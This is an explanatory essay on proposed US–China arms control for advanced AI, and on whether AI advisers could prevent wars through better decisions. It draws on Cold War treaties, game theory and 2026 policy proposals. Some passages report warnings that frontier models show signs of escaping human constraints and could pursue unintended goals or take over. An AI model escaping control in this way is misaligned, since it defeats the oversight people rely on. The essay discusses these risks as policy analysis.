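# Arms control for advanced AI between the United States and China, and whether AI advice could prevent military miscalculation

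## What is being proposed, and what do the terms mean?

Arms control for advanced artificial intelligence would have the United States and China negotiate limits on the most capable AI systems, or on their military use, much as Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear missiles. The former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison argued for such talks in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). A second idea, often raised alongside the first, is that AI systems could advise presidents and generals well enough to keep them out of disastrous wars. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has predicted that leaders with AI advisers will make better decisions. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is the obvious recent case for testing this idea.

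One could accept either claim and reject the other. Arms control requires at least two governments, each with some reason to trust the result, whereas a single government could adopt AI advice on its own. Someone who thinks a treaty on software is unenforceable might still want an AI adviser, and someone who distrusts AI advice might want a treaty even more, to keep such advice away from nuclear weapons. The two can also conflict, because a cap on frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time, would also limit the advisers that companies build on them.

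Governments have expressed both hope that AI will reduce military miscalculation and fear that it will increase it. A Russian statement reproduced in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) predicts that AI will change how states estimate the costs and benefits of their actions, "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment". China's government listed deeper "strategic miscalculation" among the dangers of military AI in a 2021 position paper quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026).

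### Arms control, verification and confidence-building

Arms control means agreed limits on what rivals may build, deploy or do with a military technology, usually with some way to check compliance. Writers have often used the term more loosely. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) describes Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 definition as the most widely used. They based arms control on the recognition that enemies share some interests: avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. This defines arms control by its purpose, so almost any cooperation between enemies would qualify. Robert Bowie, writing in the same period, used a more specific definition that required an agreement regulating some part of the parties' military capability.

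The effect of an arms control agreement depends heavily on which quantity the negotiators choose to limit. One example is the Interim Agreement from SALT I, the first round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 26 May 1972. For five years neither side could build additional silos for land-based intercontinental missiles, and either could add launchers on submarines only by giving up older launchers. According to the State Department narrative in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the Soviet Union went from about 1,000 land-based missiles to about 1,500 during the talks. The United States had stayed at 1,054 since 1967 but was fitting its missiles with several warheads each. Because the agreement limited launchers and allowed modernisation, the competition in warheads could continue.

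Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. American and Soviet negotiators looked for limits that each side could check without entering the other's territory, and they settled on "national technical means", the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites and other sensors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) explains that satellite imaging took the place of inspectors on the ground. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or to defeat it through deliberate concealment. Satellite imaging suited missile silos because they are large, stay in one place, and show up in photographs.

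A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capability. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed that the American and Soviet leaders badly needed a quick way to reach each other, and on 20 June 1963 the two countries signed an agreement to set up the Washington–Moscow hotline. It provided for teletype terminals in both capitals, connected by a telegraph cable with a radio circuit as backup. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the United States used the link during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to keep the Soviet Union from misreading American fleet movements in the Mediterranean.

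Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, described the hotline as a "practical step forward in arms control and disarmament". It was not arms control in the narrower sense, because neither country had to give up any weapons. This distinction matters for current diplomacy. After the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan classes both as confidence-building measures, arguing that they do not restrict AI development in either country and include no verification or enforcement.

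### Miscalculation, inadvertent escalation and accident

A miscalculation is a decision to fight or escalate based on a false belief about strength, resolve, likely losses or intent. Probasco and colleagues retell one of the oldest recorded cases, from Herodotus. In the sixth century BCE, King Croesus asked an oracle whether he should attack the Persians, and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. The answer was accurate, but Croesus thought it meant the Persian empire, and his attack led to the destruction of his own.

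In inadvertent escalation, a conflict grows because one side reads the other's action as more threatening than it was meant to be. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force, gives China's entry into the Korean War as a leading example. In late 1950 United Nations forces drove north through Korea. American officials had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to signal that it would fight, but did so too subtly and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. China entered the war, and two more years of attrition followed.

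In a technical accident, a machine or procedure fails and produces an event that nobody intended. In June 1980, computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, began putting the digit 2 into routine messages that should have reported zero missile launches. Screens at US Strategic Air Command showed 2 submarine-launched missiles on their way, then 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Commanders called off further action because the satellites and radars showed no missiles. The Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip. However, the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) records that Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that technicians had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again.

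These categories overlap. If Carter had ordered a launch in June 1980, the accident would have become a miscalculation, a decision to fight based on a false belief. It is still useful to distinguish them because their remedies differ. Better engineering and training reduce accidents. Threats do little against inadvertent escalation, because the side that causes it does not know it is crossing a line. The RAND researchers write that such an adversary needs to be "enlightened" rather than frightened, and a hotline can help with that. Preventing miscalculation requires correcting the decision-maker's false belief, which is what enthusiasts want AI to do.

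The value of AI advice in preventing war depends partly on how wars begin. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have started without policymakers' authorisation. Even in Korea, Chinese leaders chose to send their army across the border. If leaders mostly choose to go to war, the quality of their information could matter a great deal. But a leader can also authorise a war while understanding the odds accurately, and better advice would not prevent such a war.

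### What a decision-support system does

A decision-support system is software that informs or advises a human who makes the decision. The ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes such systems as computerised tools whose outputs are analyses, recommendations and predictions. Suppose that a general is watching a neighbour's army gather near the border. Drawing on the functions set out by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, and on the list of proposed uses in Probasco and colleagues, a full system would go through roughly these steps:

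1. It gathers reports. Satellite images, intelligence documents, the positions of friendly units, weather, supply records and social media posts all go into one store of information, which the software keeps up to date.
2. It summarises them for a particular user. An air-defence officer gets the approaching aircraft and the units free to intercept them; a supply planner gets the units about to run short of ammunition.
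3. It estimates what is happening: which forces are across the border, where they are moving, and whether the pattern is unusual.
4. It forecasts. How likely is it that the build-up is preparation for war? What are the chances that a given response would succeed?
5. It proposes courses of action, perhaps moving certain units forward or sending a warning.
6. It criticises a plan or a conclusion, a practice that soldiers and analysts call red-teaming. A US intelligence research agency, IARPA, runs a programme that develops software to challenge analysts' findings in this way.

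After the general decides, some systems also help carry out the decision. Once a person approves, the US military's Maven Smart System sends target data and firing orders to artillery units. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco treat that kind of automation and direct connections to other military software as part of what defines an AI decision-support system. The ICRC's looser description also covers a president who types a question into a chatbot and acts on the reply. People arguing about AI advisers easily shift between these two meanings, though the chatbot may have none of the live data that makes Maven useful.

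The six steps also differ in difficulty. A staff officer can often check a summary against the original reports, or an estimate against a fresh photograph. Forecasting what an enemy will do is harder. Probasco and colleagues compare it to a coin toss, since a person can flip a fair coin until certain that heads comes up half the time and still not know how the next flip will land. They also cite research finding that few tactical or operational models, apart from those built on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

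There is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines it as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator (Congressional Research Service, 2026). If an operator has already selected the target, or a specific group of targets, the Pentagon calls the weapon semi-autonomous. The directive does not cover decision support software, even when it recommends targets or ranks a commander's options. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, want the Pentagon to address this gap. An officer who approves a long list of machine-ranked targets may exercise very little judgment, even though a human has formally chosen each one.

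Automated nuclear launch is even further removed from advice. The closest known example is Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s because it feared that an American first strike would kill its leadership. Under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would transmit firing orders to missiles in their silos. As the National Security Archive describes it, Perimeter was therefore only semi-automatic.

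Human control is the requirement that a person makes the decision to use force. A strict version would rule out a fully automatic Perimeter but would allow an AI adviser, because a person would still make the decision, however much the adviser had shaped their beliefs.

### Three levels of decision

Political leaders decide whether to go to war. Commanders decide how to run a campaign: where to attack, in what order, with what supplies. Officers and crews decide which target to strike. People make terrible mistakes at every level. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place Napoleon's invasion of Russia and Churchill's Gallipoli disaster at the top of the range, and at the tactical end the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. (Gallipoli probably belongs in the middle. Britain was already at war in 1915, and the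 error concerned where and how to fight.)

Research on military AI has concentrated on the battlefield. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) call for more research on the "war-room", where leaders deliberate over whether to go to war. That decision falls under the United Nations Charter, which restricts the resort to force, whereas international humanitarian law governs conduct once a war is under way. Erskine and Miller see two ways AI could affect the decision. Leaders might consult a decision-support system but make the final decision themselves. Or a state might automate its self-defence, such as its response to a cyberattack, and so let a machine start a war.

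An AI system's success at one level of military decision-making is poor evidence of how it would perform at another. The most quoted result for military decision support comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. This does not show that the 20 people chose better targets, and it is even weaker evidence that a similar system could have persuaded a leader such as Napoleon not to go to war.

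American campaign planners work to a 72-hour cycle for air strikes, during which they match hundreds of targets to weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could shorten the cycle considerably, but find that the main obstacle is access to data, much of which sits in individual units' spreadsheets and slides. The crucial facts for a decision to go to war, such as how long the other country's population will resist and whether its allies will send weapons, may not be on any computer. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. It adds that data about war are scarce in any case.

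Targeting also provides more feedback than decisions about going to war. Analysts can compare the damage from hundreds of air strikes with the plans, but governments rarely start major wars, and nobody can observe what would have happened had they held back. Targeting failures are no better a guide than successes to how well software would advise on war. If it mistakes a hospital for a barracks, the cause may be a fault in image recognition that is unrelated to how well it judges a foreign government's resolve. The claim about Ukraine concerns the decision to go to war, so the evidence for or against it has to come mainly from forecasts of wars and simulated crises, not from Maven's record with artillery.

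## Why do some argue that the United States and China should negotiate limits on AI?

Kissinger and Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in Foreign Affairs in October 2023, a month before an Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. They hoped that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping would use the summit for a private conversation about AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. During the Cold War, two enemies who saw each other as mortal threats still found that they shared some interests in controlling nuclear weapons.
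2. Only the United States and China have the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated AI models.
3. The opportunity is brief, because restraints have to come before each country builds AI into its security.
4. Washington and Beijing should therefore talk to each other first and bring in other countries later.

### What the nuclear rivals had in common

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted more states to get the bomb. Each also feared that terrorists or other rogue actors might steal a weapon, including one of its enemy's, so each gained when the other guarded its arsenal well. Allison's 2024 paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, *The National Insecurity of AI*, gives the example of permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the president's authorisation. Once the United States had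 them, it wanted the Soviet Union to have an equivalent. According to Allison, each side would have preferred a monopoly to a duopoly, and a duopoly to a small club. Since they could not both have a monopoly, they worked together to protect the duopoly.

Kissinger and Allison do not expect AI to follow the same path as nuclear weapons, for three reasons. First, governments built the bomb, but private companies are building AI, and they compete so hard that they will give national interests too little weight. Second, a rival can count nuclear weapons because they are physical objects, while AI is digital and its deployment is hard to observe. Third, nuclear arms control took decades, and they think AI is moving too fast for long negotiations. Restraints must be in place before machines begin to set their own objectives, which some experts in 2023 expected within five years.

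Elon Musk called for a six-month pause in AI development, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for abolishing the technology, and the psychologist Gary Marcus for a global body to control it. Kissinger and Allison compare these ideas with failed proposals from the 1940s, such as the American plan of 1946 to hand atomic weapons to a United Nations authority, which the Soviet Union rejected. Such plans require leading states to give up some of their sovereignty. According to Kissinger and Allison, no great power has ever declined to develop a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. Even Britain and France, which were under American protection, built their own bombs.

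This generalisation is hard to reconcile with the rest of their article. They want guidelines to prevent "the most dangerous advances" in AI as well as its most dangerous applications, and preventing an advance means stopping someone from developing it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 suggests a partial solution, because it limited the missile defences each side could deploy but not the knowledge of how to build them. But developing and deploying are harder to separate for software, because a company that has trained a dangerous model already has a finished product that it can copy at almost no cost.

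They first proposed modest steps. Biden and Xi would each explain how they judged the risks, what their country was doing about catastrophic applications, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. A joint advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists would prepare the next round. In the United States, the president and Congress would set up a commission to propose mandatory safeguards, including stress tests for extreme risks before a company releases a new model. Formal negotiations, the only step that could produce arms control in the narrower sense, would come later. They would begin among countries with advanced AI programmes and aim to create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

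Something like the advisory group already existed. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS, 2026) says it has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019.

### Are there still only two AI powers?

Kissinger and Allison's claim has held up as to who can train the best models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index of general ability on 3 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337. An American model had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

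These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they only roughly measure the gap between the two countries. A Chinese company may have an unreleased model better than Kimi, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. However, no third country appears near the top. Zhou Li (周力, 2026) writes in the Chinese commentary *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance") that the gap between the United States and China is narrowing, while European firms such as France's Mistral look for openings in applications.

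The claim is much weaker about who can use capable models. On 1 September 2026, the four best models on a widely used index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag is longer for cyber capabilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs at the level closed models had reached half a year earlier.

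The open publication of AI models weakens the comparison with nuclear arms control where it was most useful, in preventing the technology's spread. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated above all to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, which was possible because building them required enriched uranium or plutonium and a large industrial complex. Leading Chinese AI companies publish their models as a business strategy, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Washington and Beijing still have authority over the companies that publish models. But an agreement between them could keep a new capability from spreading only if it covered publication, and it still would not affect models already released.

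### The case in 2026

Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser for four years and worked to keep the American lead in AI, argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that intense competition makes diplomacy more necessary. He worries that terrorists could use AI to design new bioweapons or paralyse infrastructure, that military systems could start a conflict by accident, that trading software could crash a market, and that a powerful AI system could pursue aims its creators did not intend.

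American and Chinese interests overlap more on some of these risks than on others. Neither government gains from a terrorist with a new virus or an AI system that nobody controls. Military escalation is a harder case because both governments want to avoid an accidental war but also want the faster weapons that make one more likely.

Sullivan agrees with Kissinger and Allison that private development and the difficulty of counting algorithms set AI apart from nuclear weapons, and he adds three more differences. The line between a nuclear power station and a bomb is fairly clear, and the IAEA has long experience of policing it, but the same AI model can speed up medical research and help someone kill. Nuclear arms control dealt mainly with states threatening other states, whereas AI also brings dangers from terrorists and from the systems themselves. Experts also disagree on whether AI will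 spread over decades like other technologies or become superintelligent within a few years. Sullivan concludes that AI needs "more innovative approaches than arms control". He asks for sustained, senior-level talks about risk but does not propose any caps. He warns that progress will be slow, because it took him more than a year to obtain one joint sentence about human control of nuclear weapons.

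Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. He cites as precedents agreements on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation, and, from the past two years, a UN convention against cybercrime and an ocean conservation treaty. He favours a "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk", under which states would agree on definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and ways of responding together.

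Apart from nuclear proliferation, Greminger's examples are rather easy cases. For instance, no country thought that the chemicals that thin the ozone layer would let it dominate the world. Many people do expect AI to bring such dominance, including Donald Trump, who said in July 2026 that whoever wins the AI race is "probably going to win, period".

### When does restraint pay?

Game theory shows how much it matters whether Trump is right. Suppose each government can either restrain its AI development or race. Each gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race. A government that restrains while the other races gets 0. These numbers are illustrative, and the argument depends on what a government gets by racing while the other restrains.

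Suppose a country that races alone gets a payoff of 4, because it gains a lasting advantage and keeps control of its AI. The first number in each cell is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The AI race between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better by 1 in both cases, however much the United States trusts China. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

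If a country that races while the other does not also endangers itself, perhaps because hurrying makes it likely to lose control of what it builds, its payoff falls from 4 to 2.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or a trust dilemma. Each country now does best to show restraint if the other does, and still does best to race if the other races. Let *p* be the probability Washington assigns to China showing restraint. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 3*p* for the United States, and racing has 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is at least 50 per cent.

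The threshold rises as the danger falls. If racing alone is worth *T*, restraint is worthwhile when *p* is at least 1/(4 − *T*), provided that *T* is below 3. The United States would have to be 67 per cent confident in China if *T* were 2.5, and 91 per cent confident if it were 2.9. A government that considers the danger real but small would therefore need a very high level of trust.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma because the race is so dangerous. The prisoner's dilemma fits the view that AI is a decisive weapon its owner can control. It may also fit narrower military systems. In one scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, a defence minister negotiating over autonomous strike drones gets the best outcome by accelerating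 while the rival keeps to the limit. The same collection treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The same two governments could therefore face different games over different parts of AI.

Some people would reject both tables, because both assume that mutual restraint is better than mutual racing. Someone who expects AI to bring mostly growth and better medicine, with dangers that companies can handle as they arise, would think both countries are better off developing it quickly and would see no dilemma for a treaty to solve.

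Arms control can also work in a prisoner's dilemma if the choice is repeated. Suppose the governments face the same choice every year, and each would respond to a breach by racing ever after. Each government gets 3 a year while both keep the agreement, but breaking it yields 4 once and then 1 a year. Restraint is worthwhile as long as each government values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. This repeated game is closer to how the superpowers dealt with missiles, although it requires each side to notice a breach. It stops working if a one-year lead could settle the contest for good, as people who talk about winning the AI race often believe. Promised penalties would not help much in that case. Katzke and Futerman argue that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when a state thinks its survival is at stake.

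*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model, which treats loss of control over AI as a harm to both countries, whoever causes it, because a country that holds back is still in danger if its rival races. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and varies how bad the catastrophe is compared with the benefit of winning safely. In the model, both countries race if the catastrophe is mild, and both pause, without needing to trust each other, if it is bad enough. Between these extremes, there are two other possible outcomes. One is a trust dilemma, in which each country is willing to pause only if it expects the other to do the same. In the other, the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

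In this model, two countries are most tempted to race when they are almost level. A gap of around three months would put the United States and China close to that point, which would make Kissinger and Allison's proposal harder to achieve. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, but they expect it to grow as governments take loss of control more seriously.

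Some argue that fear of losing control of AI could push the United States and China to negotiate, as fear of nuclear war did for the superpowers in the Cold War. According to *The Path to AI Arms Control*, American intelligence estimated by 1962 that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful US first strike. This made "winning" a nuclear war unattractive, as loss of control would for winning an AI race. But nobody can estimate the effects of losing control of AI the way both superpowers could estimate what a warhead would do to a city, and Allison wrote in 2024 that no one knows how likely such risks are.

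### Is Beijing worried?

An agreement to limit AI depends on both governments seeing the danger. Suppose Washington believes it is in a stag hunt, where each side does best by cooperating if the other does too, while Beijing believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Beijing will race, and Washington, expecting this, will race too. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) therefore wants China to be "properly scared".

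The best recent evidence that some Chinese officials are worried about AI is an essay published on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival, according to the essay. It also warns that automated command systems leave less time for decisions, so an algorithm's misjudgment could quickly escalate a conflict. Qiushi's website (求是网) republished the passage on dangers eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

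Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative an outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post cautions that readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. It also describes Chinese laboratory leaders talking openly about AI that improves itself. One company, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

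Qing Yuan's recommendations are much milder than the warning. The essay says that AI must stay under human control, but it recommends starting cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. It blames unnamed countries for repeated export controls, which it says have eroded trust between the major powers and held up cooperation on military AI. Two months earlier, according to the Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Beijing was dismissing American warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering" and worrying more that people would use AI to tear society apart. Qiushi's essay is some evidence that Chinese officials have considered losing control of AI, but it is weak evidence that they would accept a limit on their own companies.

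### Objections and replies

Allison acknowledges that many American strategists consider talking to China about AI risk a "fool's errand". The two countries are rivals in almost everything, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) argues that the United States is unlikely to persuade China to help build a non-proliferation regime while enforcing another one against it. Chatham House, a London think tank, says competition between the two countries has stalled talks on global AI governance.

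Defenders of talks reply that relations were worse during the Cold War. Anthony De Luca-Baratta, in The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, points out that Nixon signed the SALT I agreement and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 while fighting Soviet-aligned North Vietnam. He proposes starting with joint research on AI safety, which needs little trust because scientists publish most of that work anyway. His argument is a good answer to the claim that rivals cannot cooperate at all, but it is less convincing on the chip controls. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles than the United States, so a freeze did not lock it into second place. China's leaders could reasonably suspect that an AI agreement, combined with chip controls, would lock China into second place.

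Others object that the United States would give up an advantage by accepting limits. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as quoted by Roussel and colleagues. The institute pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Allison agrees that the United States must remain the leader in AI but still favours exploring arms control.

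Kissinger, Allison and Sullivan are not asking the United States to restrain itself alone, but even a mutual limit can restrict the leading country more. If both countries agreed not to go beyond today's best American model, American companies would have to stop at once, while Chinese companies could continue until they caught up, perhaps in three months. Talks and exchanges about safety would not have this effect.

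If AI progresses steadily, the United States would lose little by giving up a lead of a few months. If AI systems soon start building much better successors, that lead could be decisive, but people would also be most likely to lose control of AI in that situation. The case for racing therefore depends on AI being powerful enough to make a short lead decisive and still manageable by people in a hurry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race could end in defeat, war or humanity losing control of AI, and that nothing guarantees an American victory. It also argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so.

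Proponents of negotiation concede much of the remaining objection, that the nuclear analogy fails. In 2023 Kissinger and Allison called the differences between AI and nuclear weapons "at least as significant as the similarities", and a year later Allison considered the differences more important. Proponents still draw a narrower lesson from the Cold War, that deadly enemies can identify shared interests and act on them. One clear case is enough to show that this is possible, and the Cold War provides several.

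The same history is much less encouraging about timing. The Soviet Union rejected international control in 1946 and tested its own bomb in 1949. The superpowers did not sign SALT I until 1972, after each had built an enormous arsenal. Their earlier agreements, such as the ban on testing in the atmosphere, left both free to keep building weapons. Kissinger and Allison want the United States and China to restrain AI before they come to depend on it for their security, but nuclear rivals never limited their main weapons that early.

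## What would an agreement restrict?

The proposals range from exchanging safety tests, which would restrict nothing, to banning any new training run on the scale of today's leading models. The milder proposals would be easier to negotiate but would barely affect the race for more capable AI.

### Shared research and testing

In the mildest proposal, American and Chinese experts would exchange methods for finding and fixing dangerous behaviour in AI models. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, want the two governments to develop a shared understanding of the risks and best practices for reducing them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* endorses the idea and suggests starting with a few risks that engineers can treat as technical problems. Some models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical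 or nuclear weapons. Unreliable models could cripple critical infrastructure through defective code or mistaken recommendations. The two sides would compare their testing protocols and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Neither government would have to slow its companies down or change its laws. In ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), Daniel Castro compares such work to American and Soviet collaboration on nuclear safety. The main drawback is that a good test of whether a model can help make a virus contains some of what a weapon-maker needs to know, so each side would have to choose carefully what to share.

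Shared tests help developers find dangers they have overlooked, but do little about dangerous abilities that a government wants. For example, if a test shows that a model can shut down a power grid, the army may want to use it even though the result alarms the company's safety team.

Even talks of this kind arouse suspicion in China. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, worries that if the two sides deal only with what they can agree on today, they could lock themselves into rules that new technology makes obsolete. He still thinks that doing nothing would be worse.

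### Limits on use

A limit on use forbids using an AI system for a particular task but leaves everyone free to build the system. In the best-known example, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that a human, not AI, must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) calls this a "modest accord". The agreement would rule out a fully automatic version of Perimeter. In the false alarm of June 1980, a machine with authority to launch might not have checked the satellites and radars as the commanders did.

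A wider rule would require a human order for any major attack, including a conventional strike or a large cyberattack. It would address Erskine and Miller's concern that a state could let a machine start a war by automating its self-defence.

Most governments would give up little by accepting the nuclear rule. A government that fears a first strike could kill its leaders would give up more, because automatic retaliation could still happen after their deaths. The wider rule would be harder to accept, since an army that waits for a person's approval may lose to one that does not. Negotiators would have to decide which attacks count as major, and both militaries would probably insist on an exemption for shooting down incoming missiles.

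Neither rule covers advice. A president who launched because an AI system wrongly reported an attack would still have complied with the Lima agreement.

### Keeping dangerous models from third parties

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang say they think rival powers can cooperate against terrorists even while threatening each other. All three want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, tracking their locations and stopping smugglers. Companies would guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. They would also screen users' requests for signs of malicious use, as firms that synthesise DNA screen orders for known pathogens.

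Guarding weights against theft is pointless if the developer publishes them, as leading Chinese companies do. Screening fails too, because a person who downloads a model can run it without the screening. An agreement would therefore have to require companies to test their models before publication and hold back the dangerous ones.

Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* describes one way to do this. Every model would need a safety certificate, and the United States would bar cloud providers and hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face from distributing foreign open models without one. The United States could impose this rule on its own, but sites outside its jurisdiction could still offer the models, so the rule would work much better if China adopted a similar one.

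China would give up more than the United States. Its companies use free models to win users, whereas the leading American companies mostly sell access to closed ones and might gain customers if the free alternatives disappeared. Beijing might accept a narrow rule that applied only to models with, say, advanced hacking abilities. Open models lag closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, so negotiators could see in the closed models which abilities were about to become freely available and would have that long to act.

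### Limits on pace

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, feared that once AI systems automate AI research, progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted a slowdown to be possible if people came to want one, but did not ask for an immediate one.

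Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. His plan has three steps: evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

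*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines American legislation to limit the pace of AI development. Its most specific limit on pace is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly stronger model to improve the capabilities of later models. Under a 90-day rule, a company that finished such a model on 1 March could not use it for this purpose until the end of May.

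In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimates how much the rule would delay automation. If it started in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide distributions.

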